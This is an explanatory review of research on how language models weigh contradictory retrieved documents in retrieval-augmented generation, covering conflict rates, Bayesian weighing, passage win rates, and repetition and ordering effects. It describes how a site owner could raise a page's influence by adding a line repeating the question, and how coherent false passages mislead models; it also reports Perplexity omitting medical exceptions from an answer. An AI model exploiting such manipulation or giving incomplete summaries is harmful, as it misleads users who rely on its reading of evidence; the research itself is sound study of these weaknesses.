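# How language models weigh retrieved documents that contradict each other

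## What happens when retrieved documents disagree

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches for documents and places passages from them in a language model's input, and the model uses that input to answer a question. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have search modes of this kind (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025, *DRAGged into Conflicts*). Retrieval supplies facts that are too recent or too obscure for the model's training data, but it also brings in any disagreements between the documents. The system then has to decide what to conclude from the conflicting passages, which may be that the matter is unsettled. Most people who read the answer will never open the documents, so they depend on the model's summary of the evidence for and against.

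*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) uses the question "is aspartame linked to cancer?" as its running example. Aspartame is an artificial sweetener, and a Google search on the question returns pages on both sides. For "yes", the paper shows a Medical News Today article about an observational study that found a 13% higher risk of cancer among people who consumed large quantities of sweeteners. For "no", it shows a Reuters article from June 2023. That article opens by reporting that the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) was about to list aspartame as "possibly carcinogenic to humans", then quotes industry bodies that objected and adds that regulators around the world authorise the sweetener. It also mentions an observational study of 100,000 French adults, apparently the same one that Medical News Today covers, so the two pages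 support opposite answers while sharing some of their evidence.

Newer pages still disagree. A 2026 Hong Kong news story, Sing Tao Headline's *人工代糖恐增脑癌风险*, warned in its headline that sweeteners may raise the risk of brain cancer. A Romanian trade article, G4Food's *Aspartamul rămâne considerat sigur în UE, în limitele stabilite*, reported that the European Food Safety Authority still considers aspartame safe at current exposure levels.

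### From the query to the answer

Wan and colleagues built their experiment to imitate a working RAG system, so its steps make a fair map of the pipeline.

The researchers used GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite each question as two opposing statements, for example that aspartame is safe and that it is harmful, so that searching for them would find pages on both sides. They took the top 20 Google results for each statement, though the two searches returned many of the same pages. A program then reduced each page to raw text, which removed images and layout. The researchers also left out the web address, publication date and headings.

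Such systems usually pass on less than a whole page, so the next step was to choose a passage from each page. The software slid a window of 512 tokens (words or fragments of words) along the text, 256 tokens at a time. A small model called TAS-B turned the question and each window into lists of numbers, and the window whose list best matched the question's was used in place of the whole page. The match measures closeness of topic, so a careful study and a careless one can score alike.

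The model under test then received one passage for "yes" and one for "no", and was told to answer yes or no using only the information in the text. By then, the pages had lost much of what a human reader would use to judge them. Other set-ups keep more of this information. Cattan and colleagues, for example, gave the model each page's address, title and, where they had it, date.

Where the software cuts a document can even change which answer the document appears to support. On 14 July 2023, the World Health Organization published *Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released*, a joint release from two expert bodies. The International Agency for Research on Cancer classified aspartame as possibly carcinogenic, citing limited evidence. The Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives kept the acceptable daily intake at 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight and reaffirmed that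 consumption within that limit is safe. A snippet of one or two sentences from this page could suggest either that aspartame may cause cancer or that it is safe within the limit.

### Conflict between passages and conflict with prior belief

The aspartame pages disagree with one another, but a retrieved passage can also disagree with what a model learned in training. *MAGIC* (Lee, Lee and Kim, 2025) treats these as separate types of conflict. It also lists a further case, in which inconsistent training data lead a model to give inconsistent answers even without any documents. Here, "prior belief" means the answer a model gives, or the probability it assigns, before it sees any passage. The term is shorthand for that measurement, not a claim about whether models have an inner life.

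Suppose every retrieved passage reports IARC's 2023 classification of aspartame as a possible carcinogen, but a model trained on older text says, when asked without passages, that no agency lists it as one. The passages agree with each other and conflict only with the model's prior belief. If the Reuters objections are added, the passages also conflict with each other. The answer alone rarely shows which conflict shaped it, since a "no" may come from the stronger passage or from training, regardless of the passages. Instructing the model to use only the supplied text is meant to exclude prior belief but doesn't guarantee that it will.

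### Answering, checking and grading

Retrieved documents can also disagree when a model is checking a claim rather than answering a question. A fact-checking system starts from a statement, such as "aspartame causes cancer", and looks for evidence that supports or refutes it. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) observe in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* that these systems typically assume the documents are consistent with one another, so they may stop searching once they find one passage that supports or refutes the claim. In their example, the claim is that a French nobleman born in 1492 received the title of duke of Châtellerault in 1515. One Wikipedia article supports this, but a table elsewhere in Wikipedia wrongly dates the title to 1492, so the verdict depends on which page the search reaches first.

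A model may also grade another system's answer against the documents and pass a score to a human overseer, who may not have time to read the answer or the documents. That score can hide disagreement between the documents. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) describes an answer with six claims. Each claim has at least one document that supports it, and four also have a document that contradicts them. FActScore, an established metric, treats the documents as a single source and would give this answer a perfect 1.0, so an overseer who saw only that score would have no reason to look further. The metric proposed in *ConflictScore* is the share of claims with evidence on both sides, which is 0.67 for this answer.

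In a real-world case from September 2025, the search engine Perplexity was asked whether everyone should get vaccinated. It answered that vaccination was strongly recommended for everyone, and left out the medical exceptions described in documents it had retrieved.

### How often retrieved documents disagree

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues write that for 25% of open-domain questions, retrieval returns contradictory evidence even when the question is unambiguous. The figure comes from *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2024), which has the same first author, Siyi Liu. The figure is accurate, but "contradictory" is a stronger word than the measurement supports.

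Liu, Ning and colleagues took 1,510 questions that an earlier dataset, AmbigQA, had labelled unambiguous, such as when a musician's first album came out. They collected up to ten Google results for each question and counted it as conflicted if a human annotator, reading the snippets one at a time, found more than one possible answer. They note that this is a looser test than logical contradiction, since two snippets can suggest different answers without either denying the other. Only one person annotated each question. When one of the researchers re-checked 50 of them, agreement on whether a conflict existed had a Cohen's kappa of 0.615 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), which is decent but leaves room for dispute over individual cases.

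Snippets probably push the 25% figure up. Cattan and colleagues searched "When did Toyota first come?" and got snippets with 1933, 1937 and 1955, among other dates. The full articles showed that the dates belonged to different events, such as the founding of different divisions and the release of the first cars. But the 25% covers short factual questions with one right answer. The rate is presumably higher on contested matters of health or policy, which this study did not set out to measure.

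Only 29% of the conflicted questions had an answer supported by at least half the passages, so a model often can't resolve the conflict by following the majority. The 2024 models also did worse on the conflicted questions. GPT-4o-mini gave the exact reference answer to 42.5% of them, compared with 54.1% of the others, and Claude 3 Sonnet to 35.8%, compared with 53.1%. Some of that gap may exist because questions with messy search results are harder to begin with.

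Other studies report different rates mostly because they count different things. Cattan and colleagues found some form of conflict in the results for 297 of 458 queries (65%), but they chose queries likely to produce conflict and warn that the rate doesn't show how often it occurs naturally. The 297 also include 115 queries whose results gave different but compatible answers. Excluding those leaves 182, or about 40% of all the queries.

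Semnani and colleagues used a strict definition of disagreement, looking only for outright contradictions within English Wikipedia. They sampled 700 facts, used a language-model tool to find possible contradictions, and confirmed 23 by hand (3.3%, with a 99% confidence interval of 1.6% to 5.0%). They regard this as a lower bound because the tool may miss cases. In FEVEROUS, a standard dataset for testing claim checkers, Wikipedia contradicts 7.3% of the claims labelled "supported", so a system can be marked wrong for finding real counter-evidence.

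### What the evidence adds up to

To say that a model weighs passages badly, one needs an account of weighing them well. Bayes' rule provides it, most simply in odds form. Let *H* be a claim and *E*₁ to *E*ₙ the passages:

$$\frac{P(H\mid E_1,\dots,E_n)}{P(\neg H\mid E_1,\dots,E_n)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}\times\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(E_i\mid H)}{P(E_i\mid \neg H)}$$

The first factor on the right is the odds of the claim before any passage is considered. Each later factor is a likelihood ratio, the probability of finding that passage if the claim is true divided by the probability of finding it if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 favours the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. The logarithm of the ratio is the passage's weight of evidence, so multiplying the ratios is equivalent to adding the weights.

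The formula holds only if the passages are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, seeing one passage doesn't make another more or less likely.

Here is a small example with invented numbers. Start at even odds on "yes", 1 to 1. Two passages favour "yes" with a likelihood ratio of 2 each. One passage, a stronger piece of work, favours "no" with a ratio of 1/5. If all three are independent, the odds become

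$$1\times 2\times 2\times \tfrac{1}{5}=0.8,$$

which is a probability of 0.8/1.8, or 44%. Now suppose that the second "yes" passage is a copy of the first. Given the first, the copy was bound to read as it does whether or not the claim is true, so its ratio is 1:

$$1\times 2\times 1\times \tfrac{1}{5}=0.4.$$

Odds of 0.4 give "yes" a probability of 0.4/1.4, or 29%. Counting passages would favor "yes" two to one in both cases. A third independent "yes" passage of the same strength would raise the odds to 1.6, a probability of 62%, and reverse the conclusion, while adding a thousand copies of an existing passage would leave the odds at 0.4.

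Plain copies are common. The opening text of the July 2023 release also appears, under the same title, on the Pan American Health Organization (2023) and IARC (2023) sites, so a search that returns all three has found only one piece of evidence.

Partial overlap is harder to handle, and it is common among documents about aspartame. On its page *Aspartame and Other Sweeteners in Food*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) disagrees with IARC's classification after its scientists reviewed the material that IARC had used. The two verdicts come from separate experts but rest on the same studies. According to the Food and Drug Law Institute, in *The Curious Case of Aspartame* (2024), IARC found only three observational studies that allowed it to assess a link with liver cancer. JECFA's evidence overlaps less with IARC's because, as the trade publication Food Dive reported, JECFA also reviews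 unpublished company data and IARC does not.

In such cases, the later passage's ratio should be between 1 and the ratio it would have on its own. If the second "yes" passage in the example used the same study as the first but added some checking of its own, its ratio might be 1.3 instead of the 2 for an independent passage. The odds would then be 0.52, a probability of 34%.

### Where the standard gives no number

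Nobody knows the likelihood ratio of a web page, so a reader has to estimate it. For the Hong Kong story, that means estimating how much likelier the story would be if aspartame causes cancer than if it does not. The headline suggests a large ratio, but the text describes a study of mice with implanted tumour cells. Aspartame made no clear difference to the size of the tumours, though it did change the mice's gut bacteria and the activity of some genes linked to cancer. Newspapers might well run that headline whether or not aspartame causes cancer, which would put the ratio close to 1, but another careful reader could defend a higher figure. Readers could also disagree about the starting odds, and choosing even odds is itself a judgement.

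So researchers can seldom use the rule to show that a model should have answered 44%. The rule is more useful for identifying errors. Multiplication gives the same product in any order, so rearranging the passages should not change the answer, and neither should adding an exact copy of one. Researchers can test a model for both errors without knowing any of the ratios.

The rule also needs a definite claim, and many questions are too ambiguous to provide one. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) gives the query "capital of Georgia", to which both Tbilisi and Atlanta are correct answers. Weighing the passages cannot settle which answer the user wants, because the passages concern different places. "Linked to cancer" is ambiguous in a similar way. IARC's categories reflect only hazard, meaning whether a substance can cause cancer at all, while JECFA assesses the risk at a given level of exposure.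 "Possibly carcinogenic" and "safe within the daily limit" are therefore compatible findings, and a model should not choose between them as if they conflicted. It should first ask which question the user meant, or answer both.

On matters of opinion, there may be no fact to assign odds to. The dataset that Wan and colleagues built around the aspartame question also includes "Are humans fundamentally good or evil?" Readers can learn from passages on either side who holds which view and why. The experiment still asks the model for a yes or a no, although the question isn't phrased to allow either answer.

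## Relevance, wording and fluency: which single passage wins

In the simplest conflict, one passage supports "yes" and another supports "no". A model that must answer "yes" or "no" using only these passages has to agree with one of them, and repeating the test with many pairs shows which passages tend to win. Wan and colleagues built the ConflictingQA dataset to find out what the winning passages have in common.

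### How ConflictingQA works

The researchers had GPT-4 list topics, from oncology to ufology, and then, for each topic, write yes-or-no questions that sources answer differently. Examples are "Are antidepressants more effective than placebo?" and "Do older people need less sleep?"

Claude Instant v1 and GPT-4 each judged whether each page the search returned supported "yes", supported "no" or was irrelevant, and the researchers kept only the pages on which the two models agreed. They then showed each passage to the model under test, next to a dummy page that read "This website has no text", and dropped the passage if the model's answer didn't match its label. So when the model later answers against a passage in favor of a conflicting one, a simple misreading is unlikely to be the reason. Because of this check, each model has its own version of the dataset. The version for LLaMA-2 Chat contains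 238 questions and 2,208 passages averaging 365 words.

Some of the remaining pairs don't conflict. For "Are Coral snakes found in Africa?", the "yes" passage says that Old World coral snakes live there, while the "no" passage describes where coral snakes live in the southern United States. Both can be true, so the model's choice between them shows little about how it weighs evidence.

A passage's win rate is the share of its pairings in which the model's answer agrees with it. Take a "yes" passage *p* on question *q*. Let *P*ₙₒ be the set of "no" passages on the same question, and *f* the model's answer. Then

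$$\mathrm{WR}(p,q)=\frac{1}{|P_{\text{no}}|}\sum_{p'\in P_{\text{no}}}\mathbf{1}\big[f(p,p',q)=\text{yes}\big]$$

where the bracketed term counts as 1 if the model answers "yes" and 0 if it answers "no". The order of two passages can change a model's answer, so the researchers ran every pairing in both orders and used both results. They also required at least five different opponents for each passage, which 912 of the LLaMA-2 passages had.

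Suppose a "yes" passage on aspartame is paired in turn with five "no" passages, and each pair is shown to the model in both orders. If the model answers "yes" in seven of the ten runs, the passage's win rate is 70%. A model that always chose the first passage's answer would give every passage a win rate of 50%, so this preference could not make one passage look stronger than another. However, a general leaning towards "yes" could distort the comparison by raising the win rate of every "yes" passage. The researchers therefore balanced the sample for their comparisons, so that each answer to a question had as many convincing passages as unconvincing ones.

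The researchers used win rates instead of asking the models how credible each passage was, because the models' ratings barely predicted which passages won.

### What the winning passages had in common

The researchers tested five models from 2023: LLaMA-2 Chat, Vicuna 1.5, WizardLM 1.2, Claude Instant v1 and GPT-4. For each model, they compared win rates with six measurable features of the passages.

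Readability, scored from sentence and word length, did not predict which passage won in any model, and neither did the number of different words. Positive sentiment and perplexity had small effects that varied from model to model. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, in this case GPT-2. LLaMA-2 followed passages with low perplexity, meaning more predictable wording, slightly more often.

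Similarity to the question was a much better predictor of win rate. The researchers measured it with TAS-B, the small model that had also selected each passage from its page, and found a strong correlation in every model except GPT-4. The longest run of words that a passage shared with the question also predicted winning, but more weakly. All the passages had passed a minimum similarity score, so these differences arose among texts that were already on topic.

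GPT-4 may be a real exception, but its result is based on only 38 passages, compared with 242 to 334 for each of the other models. That is too few to conclude that GPT-4, the stronger model at the time, lacked the tendency.

The correlation also doesn't prove that the models were making a mistake. A page devoted to whether aspartame causes cancer should usually count for more than a page about diet drinks that mentions cancer once. To tell whether the models were mistaken, researchers have to change a passage's relevance without changing its evidence.

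### Editing the passages

Wan and colleagues edited the "yes" passages in ten ways, mostly by instructing Claude Instant v1 to rewrite them, and measured how the win rates changed. Adding any text to a passage might shift some answers, so they compared the other edits with a control that added "Thanks for reading!" to the end, which barely changes a passage's style or relevance.

Four edits meant to make a passage more relevant raised win rates significantly above the control. One added a line at the top saying that the text below was about the question, followed by the question itself. Another added keywords, a third rewrote the passage around the question, and the fourth inserted a sentence that made the passage's answer obvious.

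The opening line is the easiest of the four tests to interpret. It contains no facts about the subject, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it should not change a careful reader's view. The inserted sentence is harder to interpret because it makes a claim. In the paper's example, on whether producing bottled water uses more water than the bottle holds, the new sentence states outright that it does. A model that follows this passage more often may be responding to the clearer claim as well as to the closer match with the question.

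In five edits, Claude added scientific references, added background information, or made the text more confident, more technical or more objective. A sixth edit added the name and phone number of an invented author. None of the six raised the win rate compared with the control, and some lowered it.

The style edits isolate style less neatly than the opening line isolates relevance. One original passage says that a landline is "probably more secure than a cell phone" and advises readers to use it to verify strange requests. The "objective" version says that landlines may be more secure and drops the advice, which makes the argument weaker as well as drier. The rewrites also left some passages sharing less wording with the question. The longest run of words shared with the question averaged 2.15 words in the objective versions and 1.97 in the technical ones, compared with 2.41 in passages that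 were unchanged except for an added contact line. The differences are small, but some of the harm may come from lost relevance.

A model that gave the new references no weight was arguably right, although this result sounds the most worrying because people often treat references as a sign of credibility. The instruction to Claude supplied no sources to cite, so Claude wrote the references from its own recall. The experiment didn't test whether the models would also ignore genuine references, which do deserve some weight.

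A website owner can add a line that repeats a likely question. Wan and colleagues point out that a company could use such edits to get its product into a model's answers more often, much as site owners already tune their pages for search engines.

### Coherent passages that are false

Earlier research had suggested that models were hard to mislead with a false passage. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) traced this to how researchers had made the passages. They usually took a true text and swapped the answer for another name, which produced sentences such as "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument." ChatGPT still answered Washington, D.C. after reading that sentence.

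Xie and colleagues had ChatGPT write whole passages instead. They first asked a model a question without documents and recorded its answer and the background it gave in support. Then they chose a different answer, and ChatGPT wrote a passage arguing for it. A second program checked that the passage supported the new answer, and it was right on 99% of the 200 examples the researchers reviewed by hand. One passage says that Néma is the capital of the Kingdom of France and the site of the royal palace, and cites the French government's website.

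Such passages were far more effective than the ones with swapped names. When eight models from 2023 received two passages that contradicted their prior belief and none that supported it, they rarely kept their original answer on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works. Among the answers that matched either side, ChatGPT kept its own in 3.7% of cases, GPT-4 in 8.9% and PaLM 2 in 15.8%. On StrategyQA, which requires several steps of reasoning, this share ranged from 2.6% for ChatGPT to 44.9% for the small model Vicuna-7B. When the models received a passage on each side, they more often followed the one that matched their prior belief.

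This is good evidence that coherence matters, but coherence here means that a passage's details fit together, not that its prose is fluent. The London sentence is grammatical, but the Washington Monument and the words "USA's capital" both point to the original answer, so the passage contains evidence against its own claim. Xie and colleagues also showed the swapped and coherent passages separately, so the comparison doesn't show which one a model would favor if it saw both.

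### Passages written by a model

*Blinded by Generated Contexts*, a 2024 paper from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, compared retrieved passages with generated ones. For each question, the researchers took the top-ranked passage from Wikipedia, usually about 100 words long, and had a language model write a background passage of about the same length. The model under test then answered the question from each passage alone. The researchers kept only the cases in which each passage contained the answer the model gave from it and exactly one of the two answers was correct.

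Finally, the model received both passages in random order. In *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024), the results on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google, were lopsided:

| Model that wrote one passage and read both | Correct when its own passage was right | Correct when the Wikipedia passage was right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.3% | 17.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 91.9% | 14.9% |
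| LLaMA-2 13B | 90.2% | 18.6% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 70.8% | 21.5% |

Choosing a passage at random would give about 50% in both columns. GPT-4 had answered every question in the last column correctly when it saw the Wikipedia passage alone, but it answered fewer than one-fifth correctly when a false passage it had written was added. The models also favoured passages that other models had written, though usually less strongly than their own.

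Poor search results don't explain the gap. LLaMA-2 7B showed nearly the same preference when the researchers replaced the top search result with a passage people had marked as the right one for the question.

Prior belief is a more plausible explanation, since a model may already favor the answer in the passage it wrote. To test this, the researchers selected questions where the model's answer without documents differed from the answers in both passages. GPT-3.5 still followed its own passage in 67.8% of these cases and the Wikipedia passage in 12.9%, and returned to its earlier answer in 0.9%. This filter may not remove prior belief completely, because a model that gives one answer when asked directly and another when asked for background may assign both a fairly high probability. But the preference for its own passage hardly changed, so agreement with the model's first answer can't be the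 main cause.

### Similarity, completeness or fluency

The model-written passages resembled the questions more closely than the retrieved ones did. In cases from the second dataset, TriviaQA, where Wikipedia was right, word overlap with the question averaged 0.37 for the model's passages and 0.18 for the retrieved ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers sorted the cases into five groups by the size of this gap, the preference for model-written text generally grew with it. They couldn't test the effect by experiment, because the models struggled to write a passage that answered the question without resembling it. Wan and colleagues' edits partly provide that test, since the opening line changed similarity directly and win rates rose.

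Retrieved passages are also at a disadvantage because the software often cuts them out of a longer article in the middle of a thought. To measure the effect, *Blinded by Generated Contexts* compared three versions of the model's passage. The first was a complete short text, the second was a longer text cut at the end of a sentence, and the third was a longer text cut wherever the length limit fell. All three were close in length and about equally similar to the question.

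The paper scores preference as

$$\mathrm{DiffGR}=\frac{\rho_{\text{gen}}-\rho_{\text{ret}}}{\rho_{\text{gen}}+\rho_{\text{ret}}}$$

where the two ρ terms are the shares of answers that match the model-written and the retrieved passage. A score of 0 means no preference, and 0.5 means that three answers follow the model-written passage for every one that follows the other. On Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75 with the complete text, 0.49 with the text that stopped at the end of a sentence and 0.48 with the text that stopped anywhere. LLaMA-2 13B went from 0.61 to 0.26 and 0.22. On TriviaQA, the LLaMA-2 score fell by a similar amount, but that of GPT-3.5 only slipped from 0.64 to 0.58.

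Removing part of the content therefore made a large difference in three of the four comparisons, while breaking off a sentence made almost none. If the models were responding to polished prose, the broken sentence should have made more of a difference. The models still showed some preference for the cut versions over the Wikipedia passages, perhaps partly because the cut versions shared more words with the question.

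A more direct test of fluency is to rewrite a passage in smoother language while keeping its content. In *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2 70B paraphrase 1,000 human-written passages from each of two question sets. On Natural Questions, this lowered the average perplexity from 36.1 to 24.7 for GPT-3.5's versions and 19.4 for LLaMA-2's. Each model then answered questions given a human-written passage and a paraphrase, both containing the right answer, and named the passage it had used.

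Neither model showed much preference for its own wording. LLaMA-2, if anything, leaned towards the human passages, and GPT-3.5 leaned towards LLaMA-2's paraphrases on one question set. The test relies on each model's statement about which passage it used, and that statement may be wrong.

When Chen and colleagues had the models write a passage directly from a question and its answer, instead of paraphrasing, GPT-3.5 chose the new passage 86% of the time on one question set and 75% on the other. LLaMA-2 chose it 38% and 57% of the time. These figures come from samples of 100 passages, but for GPT-3.5 they do much to reconcile the two papers, because the passages in *Blinded by Generated Contexts* had also been written for the question. A paraphrase has a model's smooth wording but doesn't fit the question as closely, and the preference mostly disappears when the models are given paraphrases.

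The papers also seem to disagree about whether models favour true passages. Chen and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 followed a true human passage over its own false one about 70% of the time. The figure was still 58.6% on Natural Questions items that it had got wrong in all five attempts without documents. They take this as a sign that models can recognise plausible answers. However, they had made the false passages by swapping the answer inside an existing text, so leftover clues may have given the false answers away. In *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, the model wrote each false passage from scratch, and the false passages usually won.

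There is only weak evidence that models favour fluent text when they answer from conflicting passages. Predictable wording had a small and uneven effect, readability had none, and paraphrasing made little difference. There is better evidence for the narrower claim that the models of 2023 tended to follow a passage that addressed the question in its own terms, made a complete point and didn't contradict itself. A language model asked to write about a question easily produces such a passage, whether or not its answer is true.

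### Ordinary web evidence and newer models

Even the effect of similarity may be smaller outside experiments of this kind. In *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) collected 5,490 pairs, each matching a real claim with a piece of evidence, mostly passages from web searches. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B one passage at a time and measured how far it moved each model's probabilities for "true", "false" and "none" towards the passage's position.

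No single feature explained much of the models' use of passages. Similarity to the claim was the best predictor on Xie and colleagues' artificial passages, but it correlated only weakly with use of the real ones. Both models followed refuting passages from fact-checking sites more readily. Hagström and colleagues suggest that this is because such articles use assertive language and discuss the claim directly, with several arguments, and that these features together have an effect that none has alone.

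These results don't refute those from ConflictingQA, which also used real web pages. Similarity may matter most when a model has to choose between two passages, rather than when it sees only one. The studies also used different models, and the two in the newer study are small. Still, the newer results are a reason not to assume that a model will always favor a page that repeats the question.

No published study appears to have repeated the ConflictingQA edits, or the tests that set model-written passages against retrieved ones, on models from 2025 or 2026. These experiments therefore don't show whether current models still give extra weight to a line that merely repeats the question.

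*On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG Pipelines* (2026) compared different ways of condensing or rewriting the same retrieved document, some with a language model and some without. When the versions kept equal amounts of the content needed for the answer, accuracy did not depend on whether a model had written them. For three of the answering models, the best versions made without a language model came within one or two percentage points of the accuracy achieved with a summary by Google's Gemma. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' results on paraphrases, but the evidence is indirect because the documents did not compete with one another.

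The other paper, *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), examined the search step. Across about 57.6 million query-document pairs, retrieval models tended to give higher scores to passages with lower perplexity. Model-written passages had lower perplexity than human ones. So did the passages marked as relevant in the retrievers' training data, which may be how the retrievers learned to favor it. The answering model could therefore receive a fluent page but never see a clumsier one with opposing evidence.

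## Number, repetition and order of passages

A search usually returns more than two passages, so a model may also respond to how many of them support each answer. The count alone is a poor guide because a separate study, a journalist's account of an earlier study and a copy of another passage each add one to it, even though they don't provide equal evidence.

*GraphEcho* (2026), which studies language-model agents that gather evidence from graphs, separates the effect of repetition from the effect of new sources. Write *C*(*s*, *k*) for the probability a model gives a claim after it receives *k* supporting items from *s* distinct sources. Then

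$$\text{repetition effect}=C(1,k)-C(1,1)$$

$$\text{independent-source effect}=C(k,k)-C(1,k)$$

A careful reader would show a repetition effect of about zero and a positive independent-source effect.

### When the majority deserves to win

Early evidence did not separate the effect of repetition from that of independent support. *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) gave LLaMA-2 7B sets of 5, 10 or 20 passages and varied the ratio of true to misleading ones from 2:0 to 0:2. The model tended to give whichever answer more passages supported, which the paper called "majority rule". But ChatGPT had written the misleading passages, and those for a given question all argued for the same false answer, so a model that counts repeats would behave much like one that adds up independent evidence.

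Following the majority isn't always a mistake. Suppose that every passage is independent and equally strong, with a likelihood ratio of *r* for each "yes" passage and 1/*r* for each "no" passage. With *n* passages for "yes" and *m* for "no", Bayes' rule gives

$$\text{final odds}=\text{starting odds}\times r^{\,n-m}$$

Starting from even odds, the majority answer is then always more likely to be correct. Only the margin matters, so five passages against three support an answer as strongly as two against none.

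Copying weakens this quickly. Here is another example with invented numbers. A page says "yes" with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false, which gives a ratio of 2. Each later page has a probability *c* of copying the first page's answer without checking it, and otherwise reaches its own. If the first page said "yes", the ratio for each later "yes" is

$$\frac{c+(1-c)\times 0.8}{c+(1-c)\times 0.4}$$

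With no copying, the ratio for each later page stays at 2. It falls to 1.29 when half the later pages copy and to 1.04 when nine in ten do. Starting from even odds, three independent "yes" pages are enough to outweigh one strong "no" passage with a ratio of 1/5. It takes five "yes" pages when half the later ones copy and 23 when nine in ten do.

A reader who counts agreeing pages needs some idea of how they came to agree, and the text may not reveal it. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) prove that if the same text could have come from one origin or from several, any rule that looks only at the text will give the same verdict in both cases and be wrong in one. They also point out that independence depends on the claim, since two articles can share a measurement on one point and have separate evidence on another.

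### GroupQA: paraphrases against distinct documents

In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) tested repetition with a dataset called GroupQA. GPT-4o wrote yes-or-no questions on 95 topics, such as "Does caffeine improve long-term memory?", and Naphade searched Google for a positive and a negative version of each question. Two language models labelled which answer each page supported, and 99 of 100 manually checked labels were correct. A small matching model then picked the paragraph closest to the question. The dataset has 1,635 questions and 15,058 documents, about nine per question, split almost evenly between yes and no.

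Naphade tested DeepSeek-R1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Qwen3-32B and a model labelled "Gemini-2.5-FL", presumably Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When the models received all the documents on a question, they agreed with the majority 68% to 73% of the time. These rates alone don't show that the models followed the majority. Llama agreed with the majority on 69% of questions, but reading the documents changed only 12.1% of its answers, so it must have already agreed with the majority on most of those questions before reading them.

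The repetition test gives clearer evidence. Naphade took a random 200 questions and showed the models only documents that opposed their prior answer, adding them one at a time up to a limit of ten. In the distinct condition, every new document came from a different page. In the paraphrased condition, every new document was another rewording of the same page, which a GPT-4o model had produced. Naphade reports these results:

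| Model | Answers changed: distinct | Answers changed: paraphrased | Average documents needed: distinct | Average documents needed: paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

In all four models, paraphrases of one page changed more answers than distinct pages did, by 6 to 12 points. *GraphEcho* calls this difference the independent-source effect, and here it ran in the wrong direction, since distinct pages should have changed more answers.

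Distinct documents changed more of Llama's answers than paraphrases did when the list had only one or two passages, but paraphrases overtook them as the list grew. Distinct documents also needed fewer passages, on average, to change an answer. But the averages in the last two columns cover only the answers that changed, so paraphrases may seem to need more passages partly because they eventually changed some answers that distinct documents never did.

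The gap may also be overstated. The average question has only four or five documents on each side, so the distinct documents may often have run out well before the list reached ten, whereas GPT-4o could keep producing paraphrases. If so, some of the gap comes from the paraphrase lists being longer. Many of the distinct documents were also poor. The labelling models rated three-quarters of the collection as weak, and one "no" document for a question about the economic benefits of diamond mining is just a reference to an article on mining and rice farming. Adding documents like that may do little to sway a model toward either side.

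Neither problem accounts for the basic error. In every model, the average number of paraphrases needed to change an answer was well above one, so some answers stayed the same after the first passage and changed only after the model read the same argument reworded, with no new evidence.

Naphade also tried starting with one passage on each side, then adding more to one side. The models then changed their answers much less often, and the effect of adding paraphrases faded sooner. For Llama, distinct documents now had more influence than paraphrases. Results for the smaller models were less consistent, and paraphrases still had more influence in some of their tests. Most real searches on a contested question return passages from both sides, so this version is probably closer to ordinary use than the other.

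A 2024 paper had already found something similar on a smaller scale. In *Investigating Context-Faithfulness in Large Language Models* (2024), restating a direct claim in other words did more to move models away from a remembered answer than adding details did. Repetition can even reverse a model's preference for credible sources, according to Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*

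Repetition seems to have much less effect when the passages don't conflict. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, Ross, Koopman and colleagues (2026) gave models up to five copies or paraphrases of one document, without any deliberately misleading passages. Accuracy barely changed. The largest significant changes were gains of under 4 points for a 1B model and a loss of about 3 points for a 3B model. So an engineer who tests a system only on questions with helpful documents could easily miss repetition bias.

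### Copies and split passages

A model might reasonably take two differently worded pages for two sources, but it has less reason to count exact copies of a passage separately. When Liu, Zhou and Wang gave six small and mid-sized open models four copies of a passage instead of one, the probability of the answer it supported rose by 9 to 52 percentage points, depending on the model and the dataset.

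The researchers then presented the same 160 words from one document, in the same order, either as a single record (one labelled entry in the list of results) or as four records of 40 words. In four models (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Mistral-7B), splitting the text raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 points. Merging text from four separate sources into one record reduced its influence by 9 to 32 points.

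Some of the benefit of splitting the text into four records came from the extra headings and separators. In a control, both versions had six slots and the same length, and differed only in how many slots held the text. Splitting still helped in all 16 comparisons, but by 0.6 to 13 points, and four of the effects were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

A RAG system that passes on four extracts from one long report may give that report far more weight than a system that passes on a single extract of the same total length. Developers who choose how many extracts to pass on are therefore also making a judgement about evidence. People reading the answer cannot see how many extracts the model received.

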